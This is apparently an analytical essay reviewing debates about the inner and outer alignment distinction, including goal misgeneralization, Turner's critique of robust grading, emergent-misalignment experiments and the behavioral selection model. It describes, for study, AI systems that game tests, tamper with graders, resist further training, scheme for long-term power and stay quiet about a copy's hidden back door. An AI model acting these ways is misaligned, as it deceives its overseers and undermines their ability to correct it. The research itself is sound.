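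Shah looked for a rule that would make the answers consistent. One option is to compare objectives, as the 2019 paper does, but nobody knows what the objective was. If it was "how useful the programmers judge the code to be", the farms score badly and the failure is inner. If it was "whether someone presses merge", the farms score very well and the failure is outer. To choose between them, a researcher has to decide what reward the programmers would have given in a situation that never arose. One commenter pointed out that this hypothetical reward had no effect on the network's parameters, so it can't be part of the reason the AI turned out badly. Shah agreed, and the objection seems hard to answer if the labels are supposed to identify causes.

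Another option is to classify failures only by the feedback the AI actually received. A failure is outer if the feedback was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the AI behaved badly elsewhere. Shah prefers this because it is closer to what engineers can do, which is repair the feedback or broaden the training data. But the classification depends on what counts as good feedback. If rewarding useful code is enough, both versions of the story are inner failures. If good feedback must also withhold reward from useful code that the AI wrote to deceive people, the longer version becomes an outer failure, which is the reverse of what nearly everyone answered. Most real cases will also be mixtures, and no one can say how many bad rewards make a failure outer. Asking for the root cause doesn't help much either, because there often isn't a single one.

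One commenter defended the labels for training that judges only external behavior. On this view, both versions are inner failures because nobody ever rewarded a bad pull request. Shah acknowledged that this is consistent. But the commenter also thinks any such training plan is almost certainly terrible, and that the labels stop being meaningful once feedback also depends on the AI's internal reasoning, so the defense applies mainly to plans the commenter would reject.

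Shah concluded that researchers don't need to sort failures this way at all. He would keep the idea as a way of structuring a plan:

1. Decide what counts as good feedback.
2. Build a process that gives such feedback.
3. Look for new situations in which the AI would act badly, and fix them, for example by adding them to training.

Building the feedback process is roughly outer alignment, and searching for bad situations is roughly inner alignment. He would still avoid both terms here because they mislead people in practice. He would rather talk about the quality of the feedback, the distribution of the data, and the information the model has that its overseers lack.

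Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had already said something similar in an AXRP interview that Turner quotes in his essay on the split. Christiano doesn't think anyone can look at a system and say which part is outer alignment and which is inner. He mostly uses the terms for a two-step strategy, in which developers find an objective that adequately captures what people want and then build a system that has internalized it. He also noticed that this strategy uses the objective in two different senses, since it ranks systems by how good it would be to deploy them, but the system is also supposed to adopt it, or some reflection of it, as its own goal. Turner argues that pursuing both steps makes alignment harder than it needs to be.

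### Ngo's framings

In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Richard Ngo (2022) is more willing to keep the labels. He offers several definitions and encourages researchers to switch between them. The coin example is a useful test of how far the definitions agree.

Ngo's simplest definition classifies failures by behavior. A policy that acts competently but undesirably in a new environment is an outer failure if it still earns high reward and an inner failure if it earns low reward. The coin agent is therefore an inner failure. Ngo recommends this definition for talking to mainstream machine learning researchers, but he warns that it works poorly when the new environment is very different, because there may be many reasonable ways to extend the old reward function to it.

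He then asks what caused the misbehavior. If correcting a few training rewards would have prevented it, the failure is outer. If the network had a strong inductive bias, a built-in tendency to learn some rules rather than others, the failure is inner. The coin example is hard to classify this way. The rewards on the training levels were all correct, which suggests an inner failure. But moving the coin in 2% of levels largely fixed the problem, so the bias can't have been very strong.

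Ngo mainly uses a third definition, based on what the policy is trying to achieve. It defines a goal as an internal representation of some feature of outcomes that closely tracks the policy's estimates of how valuable those outcomes are. He prefers it because behavioral definitions draw attention to the failures of existing systems, and he is more worried about future systems that pursue goals more systematically. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates would make the wall the goal, even though the policy runs straight through it. One reader of the essay was mostly confused and asked for detailed concrete examples. Judging by the CoinRun case, such examples would probably have exposed real conflicts between the definitions.

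For systems that keep learning after deployment, Ngo asks how easily new feedback changes their goals. If better rewards could have corrected a system before it caused a catastrophe, he counts the failure as outer. He doesn't say whether "easily" means 10 updates or 100,000, and he doesn't think the concept needs a sharp boundary. If it did, he would base it on Christiano's observation that the value of such feedback depends on how fast a system can do irreversible damage. Good feedback helps when a catastrophe would take many steps, but it may come too late if a system can disable human control in a few.

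Ngo also expects the boundary between inner and outer failures to move. Today's rewards depend on what a network does, but researchers have proposed rewards that also depend on its internal activations. If those work, a hidden bad motive becomes something the reward failed to penalize, so it counts as an outer failure instead of an inner one. Ngo considers this an advantage, because outer failures are easier to see and fix. But it also means that classifying a failure requires knowing what tools the developers had.

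### Training stories and goal misgeneralization

Hubinger himself proposed a framework, the "training story", that doesn't start from the split. Turner quotes its two parts with approval. The training goal is a mechanistic description of the model the developers hope to get, and the training rationale explains why training will produce that model and not a different one.

For the coin agent, the goal might be a network that locates the coin on the screen and steers toward it. The rationale might be that only the coin gives reward. Writing these down makes the gap fairly obvious, because the same rationale supports a network that steers the agent to the right. A researcher can then move some coins, or explain why coins would be easier for the network to learn than directions, without settling whether the problem is inner or outer. The framework also works for developers who don't want a model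 that optimizes for reward, and Turner's diamond story has much the same form. The framework's weakness is that it requires a description of a network's internal workings, which researchers still have trouble checking.

The other replacement is a pair of terms for failures, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. In specification gaming, such as hardcoding the answers to a test, the behavior scores well on the training reward. In goal misgeneralization, a system competently pursues something unintended and scores badly. Shah's clear case of the first is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent circled to hit scoring targets instead of finishing the race, and his clear case of the second is the coin. A researcher can tell the two apart by running the training reward on the new behavior, without knowing whether the network contains an optimizer. Langosco and colleagues originally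 wrote "objective robustness failure" and changed the term at Shah's suggestion, partly to avoid confusion with badly specified rewards.

This vocabulary led to experiments on which wrong goals agents tend to learn. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time.

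But the yellow gem raises Shah's problem again, because Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines rather than yellow things. The training reward doesn't determine which they meant. The new terms work best where the old ones also worked, in cases with a programmed reward that clearly extends to the new situation. Still, they make it easier to see what a researcher would have to measure, and they don't imply anything about a search inside the network.

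### The split as a checklist

Researchers still use the older terms. Hubinger's 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, is organized around the inner–outer framework. He considers most current language models pretty well aligned, so he uses the split mainly to describe what could still go wrong. One reader accepted both the inner and outer problems and proposed two more: people disagree about values, and values change. If someone had aligned a powerful AI in the 1600s, we might not want to live under its values now.

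The terms are also still used in teaching. MIT's course page *Week 3* has the heading "Inner Alignment" and lists readings from as late as 2025, including work on scheming, on narrow training that makes a model broadly misaligned, and on models that tamper with their own rewards. Ngo puts reward tampering in its own category because neither label seemed right to him. The heading can cover all of these topics, but readers learn little from it about what they have in common.

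The inner–outer split can still serve as a checklist, even if it sorts failures loosely. *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* considers what should stop an AI from kidnapping people. People expect the reward function or the training data to handle this if the AI is general, but feel that the training process should handle it automatically if the AI is narrow. The essay recommends deciding in advance which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process. This makes it less likely that everyone assumes someone else has dealt with a failure, though it won't reveal the failure's true category.

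A reply to the essay distinguishes outer and inner misalignment as threats from outer and inner alignment as requirements of one particular proposal for building safe AI. Developers can deal with the threats without meeting the requirements. AI control, for example, uses measures such as monitoring to try to stop a misaligned AI from doing damage, without first fixing its goals. The commenter thinks it is reasonable to divide up the problem by these threats, and this seems right as long as nobody expects each failure to fall under only one of them.

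For CoinRun, the list would contain two questions. The first is whether the agent is ever rewarded for the wrong thing, and it isn't. The second is what else earns full reward on these levels. Running right does, and a researcher could have noticed that before moving any coins.

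## Turner's case against solving outer and inner alignment separately

Shah stopped sorting failures into outer and inner ones but kept a two-part plan for preventing them. In December 2022 Turner went further and attacked the plan itself, in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. His starting point is the strategy Christiano described on AXRP, which he breaks into steps:

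1. Write a loss function that captures what people want to a very high degree.
2. Train the AI with that function.
3. Get the AI to care about optimizing the function and nothing else.

The first step requires what Turner calls robust grading, an evaluation procedure that stays correct when a capable agent searches for whatever scores highest on it. He argues that developers don't need robust grading and probably can't achieve it. He also argues that a loss function needn't resemble the goal it instills, and that an AI devoted to a single objective would be unlike any mind we know.

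### Diamonds and evaluations of diamonds

Suppose developers want an AI that makes diamonds. It must choose between plans, so they give it a grader, such as a very smart person who estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. Then they train an actor to find plans that the grader rates highly. If the grader is good and the actor pursues high ratings, it seems that the AI should make diamonds.

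Turner thinks the mistake is already there, in the actor's motive. Imagine that the actor has found three plans:

| Plan | Diamonds produced | Grader's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Build a diamond factory | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pass off polished quartz as diamond | 0 | 5,000 |
| Word the plan so that it confuses the grader | 0 | 1,000,000 |

An agent that cares about evaluations picks the third plan, even if it understands that the plan produces no diamonds. An agent that cares about diamonds, with the same understanding of the three plans, builds the factory, because fooling the grader would not produce diamonds. Turner compares designing the first agent to building a superintelligence that cares only about toasters, then arranging the world so that it can make toasters only by making diamonds.

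A companion essay from the same year illustrates the point with a child who has been goofing off at school. His mother could make him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, or she could make him care about working hard. In the first case, he gains by finding things that would impress her, whether or not he learns anything. In the second, he notices that his friends' talk about the video game Fortnite will distract him in math class, so he makes an excuse and leaves. He still evaluates his options, but his goal is to work hard rather than to get a good evaluation.

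The actor can exploit the grading rule without tampering with the grader. For example, the rule could be how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan after thinking about it for a while. Nobody can tamper with Einstein, since he is dead, but there may still be a plan that would have misled him. Turner's argument applies to agents whose goal is a high grade, not to every use of grades. If a person watches a robot and rewards it for touching a diamond, the reward changes the robot's parameters, and the robot may come to care about diamonds rather than the person's opinion.

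Turner is 95% confident that any such objective will have inputs that score very well for reasons unrelated to what the developers wanted. His reasons are that there are exponentially many possible plans, the agent searching through them is superintelligent, and real tasks lack crisp definitions. In the companion essay, he is still about 90% confident that developers won't secure a grader against the actor, even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. He makes an exception for graders that approve only a few plans the developers wrote out in advance. The actor can't fool such a grader, but an AI that can only follow a list isn't much use.

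An appendix to the December essay gives a separate argument about graders that exist as physical machines. Whatever number the machine produces, an AI with enough control over its surroundings could modify the machine to produce a bigger one. Penalizing tampering doesn't help if the AI cares about its score over a long period. Say honest work scores 1 per step, while tampering scores −100 for each of the first ten steps and 2 per step once the AI controls the machine. Over 10,000 steps, honest work totals 10,000 and tampering totals

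$$10 \times (-100) + 9{,}990 \times 2 = 18{,}980$$

The argument depends on that long period. Over 50 steps, tampering totals −920 and honest work totals 50, so an agent that cares only about the near future would leave the machine alone.

Turner also notes that researchers have failed to specify an objective that a powerful optimizer could safely maximize, whether for human values, for making diamonds, or even for duplicating one strawberry and then stopping. If complicated values were the obstacle, the strawberry task should have been much easier. He infers that the difficulty comes mostly from robust grading itself. This inference is reasonable, though it rests on a small number of people's work on thought experiments.

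### Whether a direct goal avoids the problem

In reply to the companion essay, Shah wrote that nearly all the promising alignment proposals he knows of use people as a source of information about what is good, and that this information can go wrong on its way into the AI. An AI that pursues good evaluations may trick the evaluator, and training meant to instill values directly may instill the wrong ones. For example, the mother might end up with a son who values challenges that require hard work and takes harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Similarly, a trainer who mistakes a picture of diamonds for real diamonds and rewards it has started to train the AI to make pictures.

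Turner answered that values can be imperfect without leading to disaster. He imagined having a value that takes over all his decisions when someone shows him a particular QR code and is otherwise inactive. His life would probably turn out much the same. But an agent searching for the plan its grader rates highest will find the one, among a vast number, that the grader badly overrates. Turner's argument seems right about values that are weak or rarely active, but it doesn't help with Shah's examples, in which the wrong value is strong and always active, as Shah pointed out.

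They also disagreed about whether an agent with direct goals has to guard against its own errors. Any agent that picks the best-looking of many plans will tend to pick one it has overrated. If ten plans are equally good and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 diamonds, the winner will look about 15 diamonds better than it is. With a million such plans, it will look about 49 diamonds better. Shah gives the example of an AI that wants diamonds and finds a slightly cheaper process that leaves impurities. It has to work out how impure a diamond can be, and a mistake repeated across thousands of factories would be very serious.

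Turner replies that such an agent wants to avoid these errors, while an agent pursuing high evaluations looks for them. His follow-up, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, argues that values steer what an agent thinks about next, so an agent that can reflect on its own thinking will stay away from ideas likely to mislead it. A student who values learning doesn't seek out a lecture that would merely convince him he had learned something. In the diamond example, the AI could consider fewer plans or check the winning plan more carefully.

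This is the best part of Turner's case, because the two agents would use the same extra intelligence differently. But the argument depends on the agent's concept of a diamond being right to begin with. The agent protects whatever concept it has, even if training gave it "whatever looks like a diamond".

Shah thought that Turner also underestimated graders. Besides a finished plan, such as a DNA sequence to synthesize and release into a pond, a grader could see all the reasoning behind the plan and the AI's whole training history. It could also reject any plan that made the AI much smarter without improving the grader too. Turner didn't think a grader could keep up, because it would have to judge correctly every plan the AI is smart enough to consider. Neither had an experiment to settle this. Shah also made the more practical point that research on better oversight is useful on both views,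 since developers who want to instill a direct goal still need to notice when they have rewarded the wrong thing.

### A loss function that doesn't look like the goal

Turner's second argument builds on his account of reward as chiseling habits into a network. The reward doesn't have to match the behavior it is meant to teach, as with the robot that earned a little reward just for approaching a soda can. *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities*, a former appendix that he published separately in January 2023, makes the same point using the example of teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs.

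GPT-3 is another case. Developers trained it only to minimize its errors in predicting text. Pope pointed out that a user can easily get it to help choose future training examples that it will predict badly. If GPT-3 had adopted its training objective as a goal, it should have shown some resistance to that request.

Feedback can also match the developers' rule exactly and still make the AI worse. Turner imagines an AI that already cares about people. Its developers want it never to leave the lab without permission, so they search for situations in which it would. They find one where the AI believes that someone outside is dying and won't survive if it waits for permission. The AI leaves, and they penalize it, as their rule requires. The update weakens whatever led to the decision, including the AI's concern for the dying stranger, so the AI ends up caring less about people.

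Turner would focus alignment work on early and middle training, when the AI's values are still forming and people can more easily supervise it and examine its internals. A loss function meant to express human values also has to judge a superintelligence's plan for a high-tech factory correctly, but Turner thinks that judgment hardly matters. An AI that capable could set its own learning rate to zero to prevent further updates, or supply the loss itself to get the updates it wanted. His advice is sensible, but it leaves little room for error, because if feedback no longer affects a very capable AI, it can't correct values that went wrong earlier.

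Turner agrees that trainers should usually reward good behavior and penalize bad behavior, and for chess he would simply reward winning. Shah compares the idea that training finds networks with high reward to Newtonian mechanics, and the more accurate but harder to use account of individual updates to quantum mechanics. Turner accepts the simpler version for chess because a program has access to the whole board and can check who won. He doubts that it works for an AI whose actions people can't fully observe or score.

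### People as inner-alignment failures

Third, Turner sees no reason to demand that an AI care only about its objective, since he thinks an agent with many values leaves more room for error. Serving several values at once can also take few extra resources, as when a person who wants bananas and apples drives to one store and pays for fuel once. He accepts that having many values makes complete success harder, because such an AI is unlikely to care about diamonds alone. He also accepts that a weak value can disappear, just as he might decide his fear of spiders was silly and remove it through therapy.

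His main evidence is the human brain, which contains circuitry that triggers reward for things like sugar. Turner thinks this is a much closer comparison than the usual one, which treats evolution as the trainer, because reward changes a brain during a person's life. If people were inner-aligned to this circuitry, they would pursue reward or the conditions that trigger it. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade pursues neither. Turner says that past reward built the soldier's loyalty to his friends, which now drives him to do something that will end all his rewards. Human values are therefore inner-alignment failures relative to the circuitry. *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities* adds that this kind of failure has happened billions of times, each under slightly different learning conditions.

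Turner thinks the circuitry would also be a terrible thing to align to. He cites a 1986 medical case of a woman with an electrode implanted in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She found stimulation at nearly full power intensely pleasurable. Over two years she neglected her hygiene, lost interest in her husband and children, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current.

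The case shows that human reward is not safe to maximize. But it is harder to reconcile with the claim that people don't pursue reward, because this woman had a family and presumably cared about it until she could stimulate herself with a button. Turner could answer that each press trained her to seek more stimulation, as cocaine would have, but the values that reward had built earlier still didn't prevent this.

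Another difficulty, raised in a footnote to the essay, is that reward spreads to whatever accompanies it. After playing *Untitled Goose Game* with his girlfriend, Turner grew fond of geese, and he now suspects that just thinking about them is rewarding. If the same happened to the soldier, the thought of saving his friends may itself have been rewarding. The grenade still makes it hard to describe him as maximizing total reward, but what people value is harder to separate from what their brains reward than the argument implies.

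Turner estimates that all this is roughly one bit of evidence against the outer–inner plan. One bit of evidence against the plan halves the odds that it is the right approach, so someone who gave it an 80% chance (odds of 4 to 1) should drop to about 67% (2 to 1). That is a modest update for an argument that takes up so much of the essay, and it seems about right.

The human example shows that decent values can arise without a reward function that expresses them and without a mind devoted to that function, but it gives developers much less guidance on how to get the values they want. Human reward circuitry, with a lot of help from upbringing, has produced both saints and murderers. Nobody chose human values and then designed the circuitry to produce them. We also judge the results by human standards, so it isn't surprising that we find them acceptable. A developer has to choose the values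 first and then produce them in a network that differs from a brain in ways nobody fully understands.

David Udell, who helped Turner with the essay, compares the problem to raising a child. He points out that parents don't need to design a childhood in which even a genius who exploited every incentive would turn out well. Parents mostly succeed without doing this, but they start with a child whose brain already resembles theirs, and they still can't choose what the child will care about as an adult.

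### The versions Turner doesn't attack

Turner's criticism is narrower than his title suggests. In an appendix, he reviews other definitions of outer and inner alignment and accepts parts of them.

Hubinger privately gave Turner a version of the split in which the aim is a model with the same goal that the reward function describes. If the function rewards an agent for getting gold coins, the agent should care about gold coins. Turner imagines watching such an agent through one-way glass and pressing a reward button whenever it seems to have reached a coin. An agent could fool him by replacing the window with a convincing video while it touched a silver coin. But an agent that wants gold coins has no reason to do this, so the window doesn't have to be impossible to fake. Turner finds this version compatible with shard theory.

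Hubinger approved the dialogue that follows as a fair picture of his view. In it, he agrees that the reward process can be foolable in principle, but he still expects developers to need more reward data to rule out silver coins and possibly to discourage deception. By this point, Turner and Hubinger differ mostly about how good the training feedback has to be. Hubinger had already said that the biggest mistake in the original terminology was to presume that developers should look for an aligned loss function and then a model that optimizes for it.

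Christiano also qualified his position in a comment on a draft. He explained that reward only has to track human judgment in the situations the AI can reach, and only well enough that the AI can't predict where the two differ. This is a weaker requirement than grading every conceivable plan perfectly, but it is still demanding when the AI is smarter than the people grading it.

The version by researcher Daniel Ziegler requires guarantees that people can grade every training situation the AI can understand, and that the AI never makes a catastrophic decision in any situation it might face after deployment. Turner rejects both as too strong. He guesses that even Gandhi would go on a killing spree in some situation. He would rather have an AI that starts out nice and wants to stay that way, because it will avoid situations that would corrupt it. This is plausible when the AI can foresee those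 situations, but Ziegler's second guarantee would also cover traps that somebody else sets for it.

### Feedback, control and the missing design

One reader argued that even if nobody has to grade bizarre inputs, trainers must still grade ordinary new ones. A bizarre input, such as a sequence of flashing lights that brainwashes the viewer into kicking puppies, comes up only if someone searches for it. Ordinary new inputs arise from how the world works, even though the training data doesn't contain them yet. For example, a trainer of the diamond AI might accidentally show it some cubic zirconium, or its software might freeze for a few minutes and miss some diamonds. Each mistake pushes the AI's values slightly off target, and systematic mistakes keep pushing them in the same direction.

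Turner replied that only the rewards the AI receives matter, and he asked which situations trainers would have to grade correctly for the diamond plan to work. That's a good question, and nobody in the exchange fully answered it. But the objection was already about rewards the AI receives. Turner has a strong case that developers can skip the hardest kind of grading, but he hasn't shown that careless grading would be good enough.

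Another objection is that alignment is harder if Turner is right. A reviewer of the essay agreed with him that robust grading is extremely hard and that loss functions don't directly determine what an AI wants. The reviewer concluded that developers have even less control than they thought, and will probably produce an AI with bizarre values that nobody could have predicted from the training recipe. In the essay's dialogue, an imagined opponent says that people can control reward functions far better than they can control learned values. Turner agrees and asks why that matters. He argues that a network devoted to its objective would also need a very particular internal structure, and that nobody has described that structure or explained how to train it.

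That reply shows that making an AI's values match its reward may be no easier, but it doesn't resolve the reviewer's worry. If developers can't predict which values a reward will produce, they have a problem whether or not they wanted those values to match the reward. Turner himself doubts that anyone will develop a precise theory of how training shapes values soon enough.

Several readers asked for a design, and one compared the essay's proposals to a general discussion of chemical propulsion without plans for a rocket. Turner had written his diamond training story partly because someone made this complaint about a draft. In the essay he says he doesn't need a cleverer scheme, because many of the reasons to expect failure no longer apply once the old plan is dropped. For example, rewarding an AI whenever it makes someone smile is hopeless if smiles are the objective to maximize, since the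 AI could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. But the updates from that reward might build some concern for people, and Turner argues that nobody knows enough to rule this out. He also admits that a plan isn't safe just because nobody knows how it would fail, so the example supports studying simple rewards but not relying on them.

### One reward, different dispositions

Experiments from 2025 that are directly relevant to the chisel argument showed that training a language model to misbehave in one narrow way sometimes makes it misbehave much more widely. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code when users haven't asked for it may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

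Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found the same thing in 2025 in reinforcement learning like that used for Anthropic's commercial models. Their models learned specification gaming on coding tasks and became misaligned elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid's team also tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training saying that this kind of cheating is allowed. Emergent misalignment then fell by 75 to 90% in tests without the instruction, and Anthropic has begun using the technique to train Claude.

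With the instruction, the grader still rewards cheating, but the model is now doing something its user permits. Without it, the model earns reward for breaking the rules, which MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest models have learned from text to associate with bad behavior in general. So the same reward can produce quite different dispositions, depending on how the task was framed. One would expect this from Turner's account, but a researcher who looked only at the reward function would have had no reason to predict it.

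The order of training seemed to matter too. MacDiarmid and colleagues took models that had learned to cheat and trained them further on human feedback in chat-style conversations. Misalignment disappeared in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the models worked as agents.

Turner has since co-authored a related method called recontextualization. A model first answers under a prompt that discourages misbehavior. Developers then train it on those answers paired with a prompt that allows misbehavior, so it learns to behave well even when it has permission not to. The method is meant to reduce specification gaming without improving the specification, which is close to the research program he called for in his essay.

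The 2026 results are less encouraging. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which should have made writing bad code seem like ordinary obedience. This instruction was already known to reduce misalignment in standard tests. But the trained models gave misaligned answers when told to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI", while the original model and one trained on secure code did not.

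In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed 90 questions whose answers fit Hitler's biography with 3,000 harmless examples. All 90 questions asked for an unusual answer format. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 claimed to be Hitler in 31% of its answers when asked for its name in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the instruction, seven of the ten made the claim at most 1% of the time. With it, the rate rose to nearly 100% in the nine models where the method had worked at all. Some of the models also claimed to be Hitler when told to be funny while roleplaying, or even when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

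These experiments used supervised training, in which a model learns to copy given answers. MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model reasons before answering and learns from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues tried to approximate both features by training models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, it gave misaligned responses to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time under the training instruction, compared with 21.6% when it learned from another model's answers. The misaligned responses disappeared under similar or opposite instructions. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% after training on answers that included written reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier run without reasoning. The reasoning may help because it includes an innocent explanation for the wrong answer. Dubiński and colleagues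 did not test full reinforcement learning, so production models may do better than these.

Together the experiments support Turner's second argument quite strongly, because developers changed what a model became without changing what they rewarded. They give less support to his claim that robust grading is unnecessary. MacDiarmid and colleagues' models learned to cheat because their graders were faulty, and a grader that caught the cheating would have prevented the problem. The experiments also make the reviewer's worry about control more concrete. Framing can influence a model's dispositions, but in the 2026 experiments some of the bad behavior still appeared in response to cues that a developer would be unlikely to guess.

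## The behavioral selection model as a common frame for rival predictions

If the same reward can produce quite different dispositions, knowing the reward function isn't enough to forecast what a trained AI will want. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* compares several rival forecasts, including AIs that pursue reward, AIs that pursue stand-ins for it, and AIs with other goals altogether. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposed the behavioral selection model, an attempt to derive such forecasts from a single principle. Mallen describes it as mostly a repackaging of existing ideas.

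In the behavioral selection model, a pattern of cognition gains influence when it causes behavior that gets it selected. A pattern can be anything in the AI that affects its actions, such as a habit of checking for typos or a plan to become powerful. Selection includes training updates, which strengthen some patterns and weaken others, and developers' decisions about which AI to release. To predict what will drive an AI after release, a researcher asks which patterns would have caused the behavior that training and developers keep.

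### A coding agent on the graph

Mallen works this out with a causal graph. Take a coding agent whose reward on each task is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that rates the code. The main chain of causes runs as follows:

1. The agent writes some code.
2. The code passes some tests, and the reward model scores it.
3. The training program adds these numbers to get the reward.
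4. The update strengthens or weakens the patterns that led to the code.
5. The strengthened patterns influence what the AI does after release.
6. What the AI does after release has long-term effects, such as who ends up with power.

An AI could be aiming at any of these steps. Mallen picks out three kinds of motivation that would do about as well as possible in training:

- A fitness-seeker aims at step 5 or something just before it, such as reward. It wants to be selected, or wants something very close to that, for its own sake.
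- A schemer aims at step 6. It wants long-term power, for example, and does well in training because it has to be released to get any.
- A mixture of narrower drives, which Mallen calls a "kludge", aims at steps 1 and 2. One drive might be to hardcode the answers to broken tests and another to flatter the user. Together they produce what the training rewards.

When a test rejects correct code, an agent that writes a special case for it outscores one that only wants to write correct code. All three motivations lead an agent to write the special case, so training favors them equally over the honest motive unless developers fix the test or use something like inoculation prompting to bring the scores of honest motives closer to the top.

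The three kinds of agent behave differently after release. An agent might, for example, be assigned to review code written by another copy of itself and find a hidden back door. A reward-seeker reports the back door, since it cares only about its own reward and gains nothing by protecting the copy. A schemer that shares a long-term goal with the copy has a reason to keep quiet. An agent with a mixture of drives follows its habits, and is less likely than the other two to carry out a clever plan in a situation unlike its training.

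In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small language model in which this kind of selection is easy to see. They trained it on examples of two characters answering multiple-choice questions, with each question labeled A or B. "Alice" answers the A questions correctly and refuses the B questions, while "Bob" does the reverse. After this training, the model was about equally likely to answer as either character.

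The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to A questions only, with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, and accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The model could still answer B questions correctly, but it now almost always answered as Alice. Training on B questions instead had the opposite effect. Barzdukas and colleagues describe this as a clean special case of the behavioral selection model. Because the researchers had put both characters into the model themselves, the experiment doesn't show which motivations ordinary training produces.

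### What breaks the tie

When several motivations earn the same reward, which one the model ends up with depends on other influences, which Mallen calls implicit priors. One is pretraining on human text, which makes some motivations more available than others before reinforcement learning begins. Another is simplicity, which favors fitness-seekers and schemers over mixtures of motivations because a single goal that applies everywhere gets reinforced everywhere.

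A preference for speed makes schemers less likely, because they have to reason from a distant goal back to the task in front of them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which Mallen published in January 2026, adds that schemers may lose part of this reasoning during training. They have to keep checking whether doing well in training still serves their real goal, but during training the answer is always yes, so the check never changes their behavior. An AI that stops checking may end up wanting selection for its own sake.

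Counting arguments favor schemers instead. Nearly any long-term goal gives an AI a reason to do well in training, so there are far more possible schemers than possible reward-seekers. But the count means little without some idea of how likely training is to produce each goal. Nobody has measured how strong these priors are, so two people can accept the behavioral selection model and still predict very different AIs.

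There is some mathematics on how a small head start grows. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, an AI has several patterns, and pattern $i$ drives its behavior with probability $\pi_i$. Training changes the score $\theta_i$ that determines this probability at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \pi_i \,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

where $r_i$ is the average reward the pattern earns and $\bar{r}$ is the average over all patterns. If two patterns earn the same reward, the more common one gets the larger boost.

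Suppose an AI completes a task out of a wish to help in 6% of its attempts and out of a wish for reward in 4%, and fails in the other 90%. Success earns a reward of 1 either way. Under this rule, by the time 90% of attempts succeed, about 73% succeed out of the wish to help and 17% out of the wish for reward. The ratio between them has grown from 1.5 to more than 4, even though both earned the same reward for success. If the two start exactly tied, random differences in the first few samples can decide which becomes dominant.

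Geodesic considers a case with unequal rewards, in which an AI can honestly solve 80% of its tasks but cheating always works. If cheating is rare enough at the start, the AI first learns to be honest, but with enough further training it switches to cheating. In this simple model, a good starting point can decide the AI's final behavior if honesty and cheating earn equal reward, but it only delays cheating if a faulty grader rewards cheating more.

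Earlier stages of training can also act as a prior for later ones. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object with a particular color and shape. Most agents had a second stage of training, usually with a different object. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first.

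After the second stage, agents often still valued what they had learned to value in the first, even when the new goal didn't share that feature. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agent valued that feature more and learned much less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could change its final preferences considerably. The most recent reward is therefore a poor guide to an agent's goal, much as shard theory would predict. But Brown and Young could predict the agents' choices fairly well from the whole training sequence, using a simulation with only a few hidden variables. These agents are tiny, and colors and shapes are much simpler to value than power or approval.

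### A toy model of reward-seeking

Mallen's graph doesn't explain how common reward-seeking should be. The 2026 essay *Physics of RL* tries to work this out for an AI that sometimes reasons about how to get reward and otherwise relies on skills specific to the task. If $p$ is the probability that it reasons about reward, its expected reward is

$$R = p \, s_{\text{seek}} + (1-p)\, s_{\text{local}}$$

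Here $s_{\text{seek}}$ is the average reward when it reasons about reward and $s_{\text{local}}$ is the average when it doesn't.

Take $p = 0.01$, $s_{\text{seek}} = 0.6$ and $s_{\text{local}} = 0.4$. The AI earns 0.402 on average and would earn 0.6 if it always reasoned about reward. Yet training pushes it only weakly in that direction. In the simplest version, the push on the log-odds of reward-seeking is

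$$p(1-p)(s_{\text{seek}} - s_{\text{local}}) = 0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.2 \approx 0.002$$

At $p = 0.5$, the same advantage would give a push of 0.05, about 25 times as strong. Training can reinforce reward-seeking only on the attempts where it occurs, and at first those are rare. If both skills stayed fixed, going from 1% to 2% would take almost half the time needed to go from 1% to 50%.

But the skills improve with practice, and the AI gets 99 times as much practice at its local skill because it uses that skill on 99% of attempts. If both skills are equally easy to learn, the local skill passes 0.6 long before reward-seeking spreads, and reward-seeking then becomes rarer than it was at the start.

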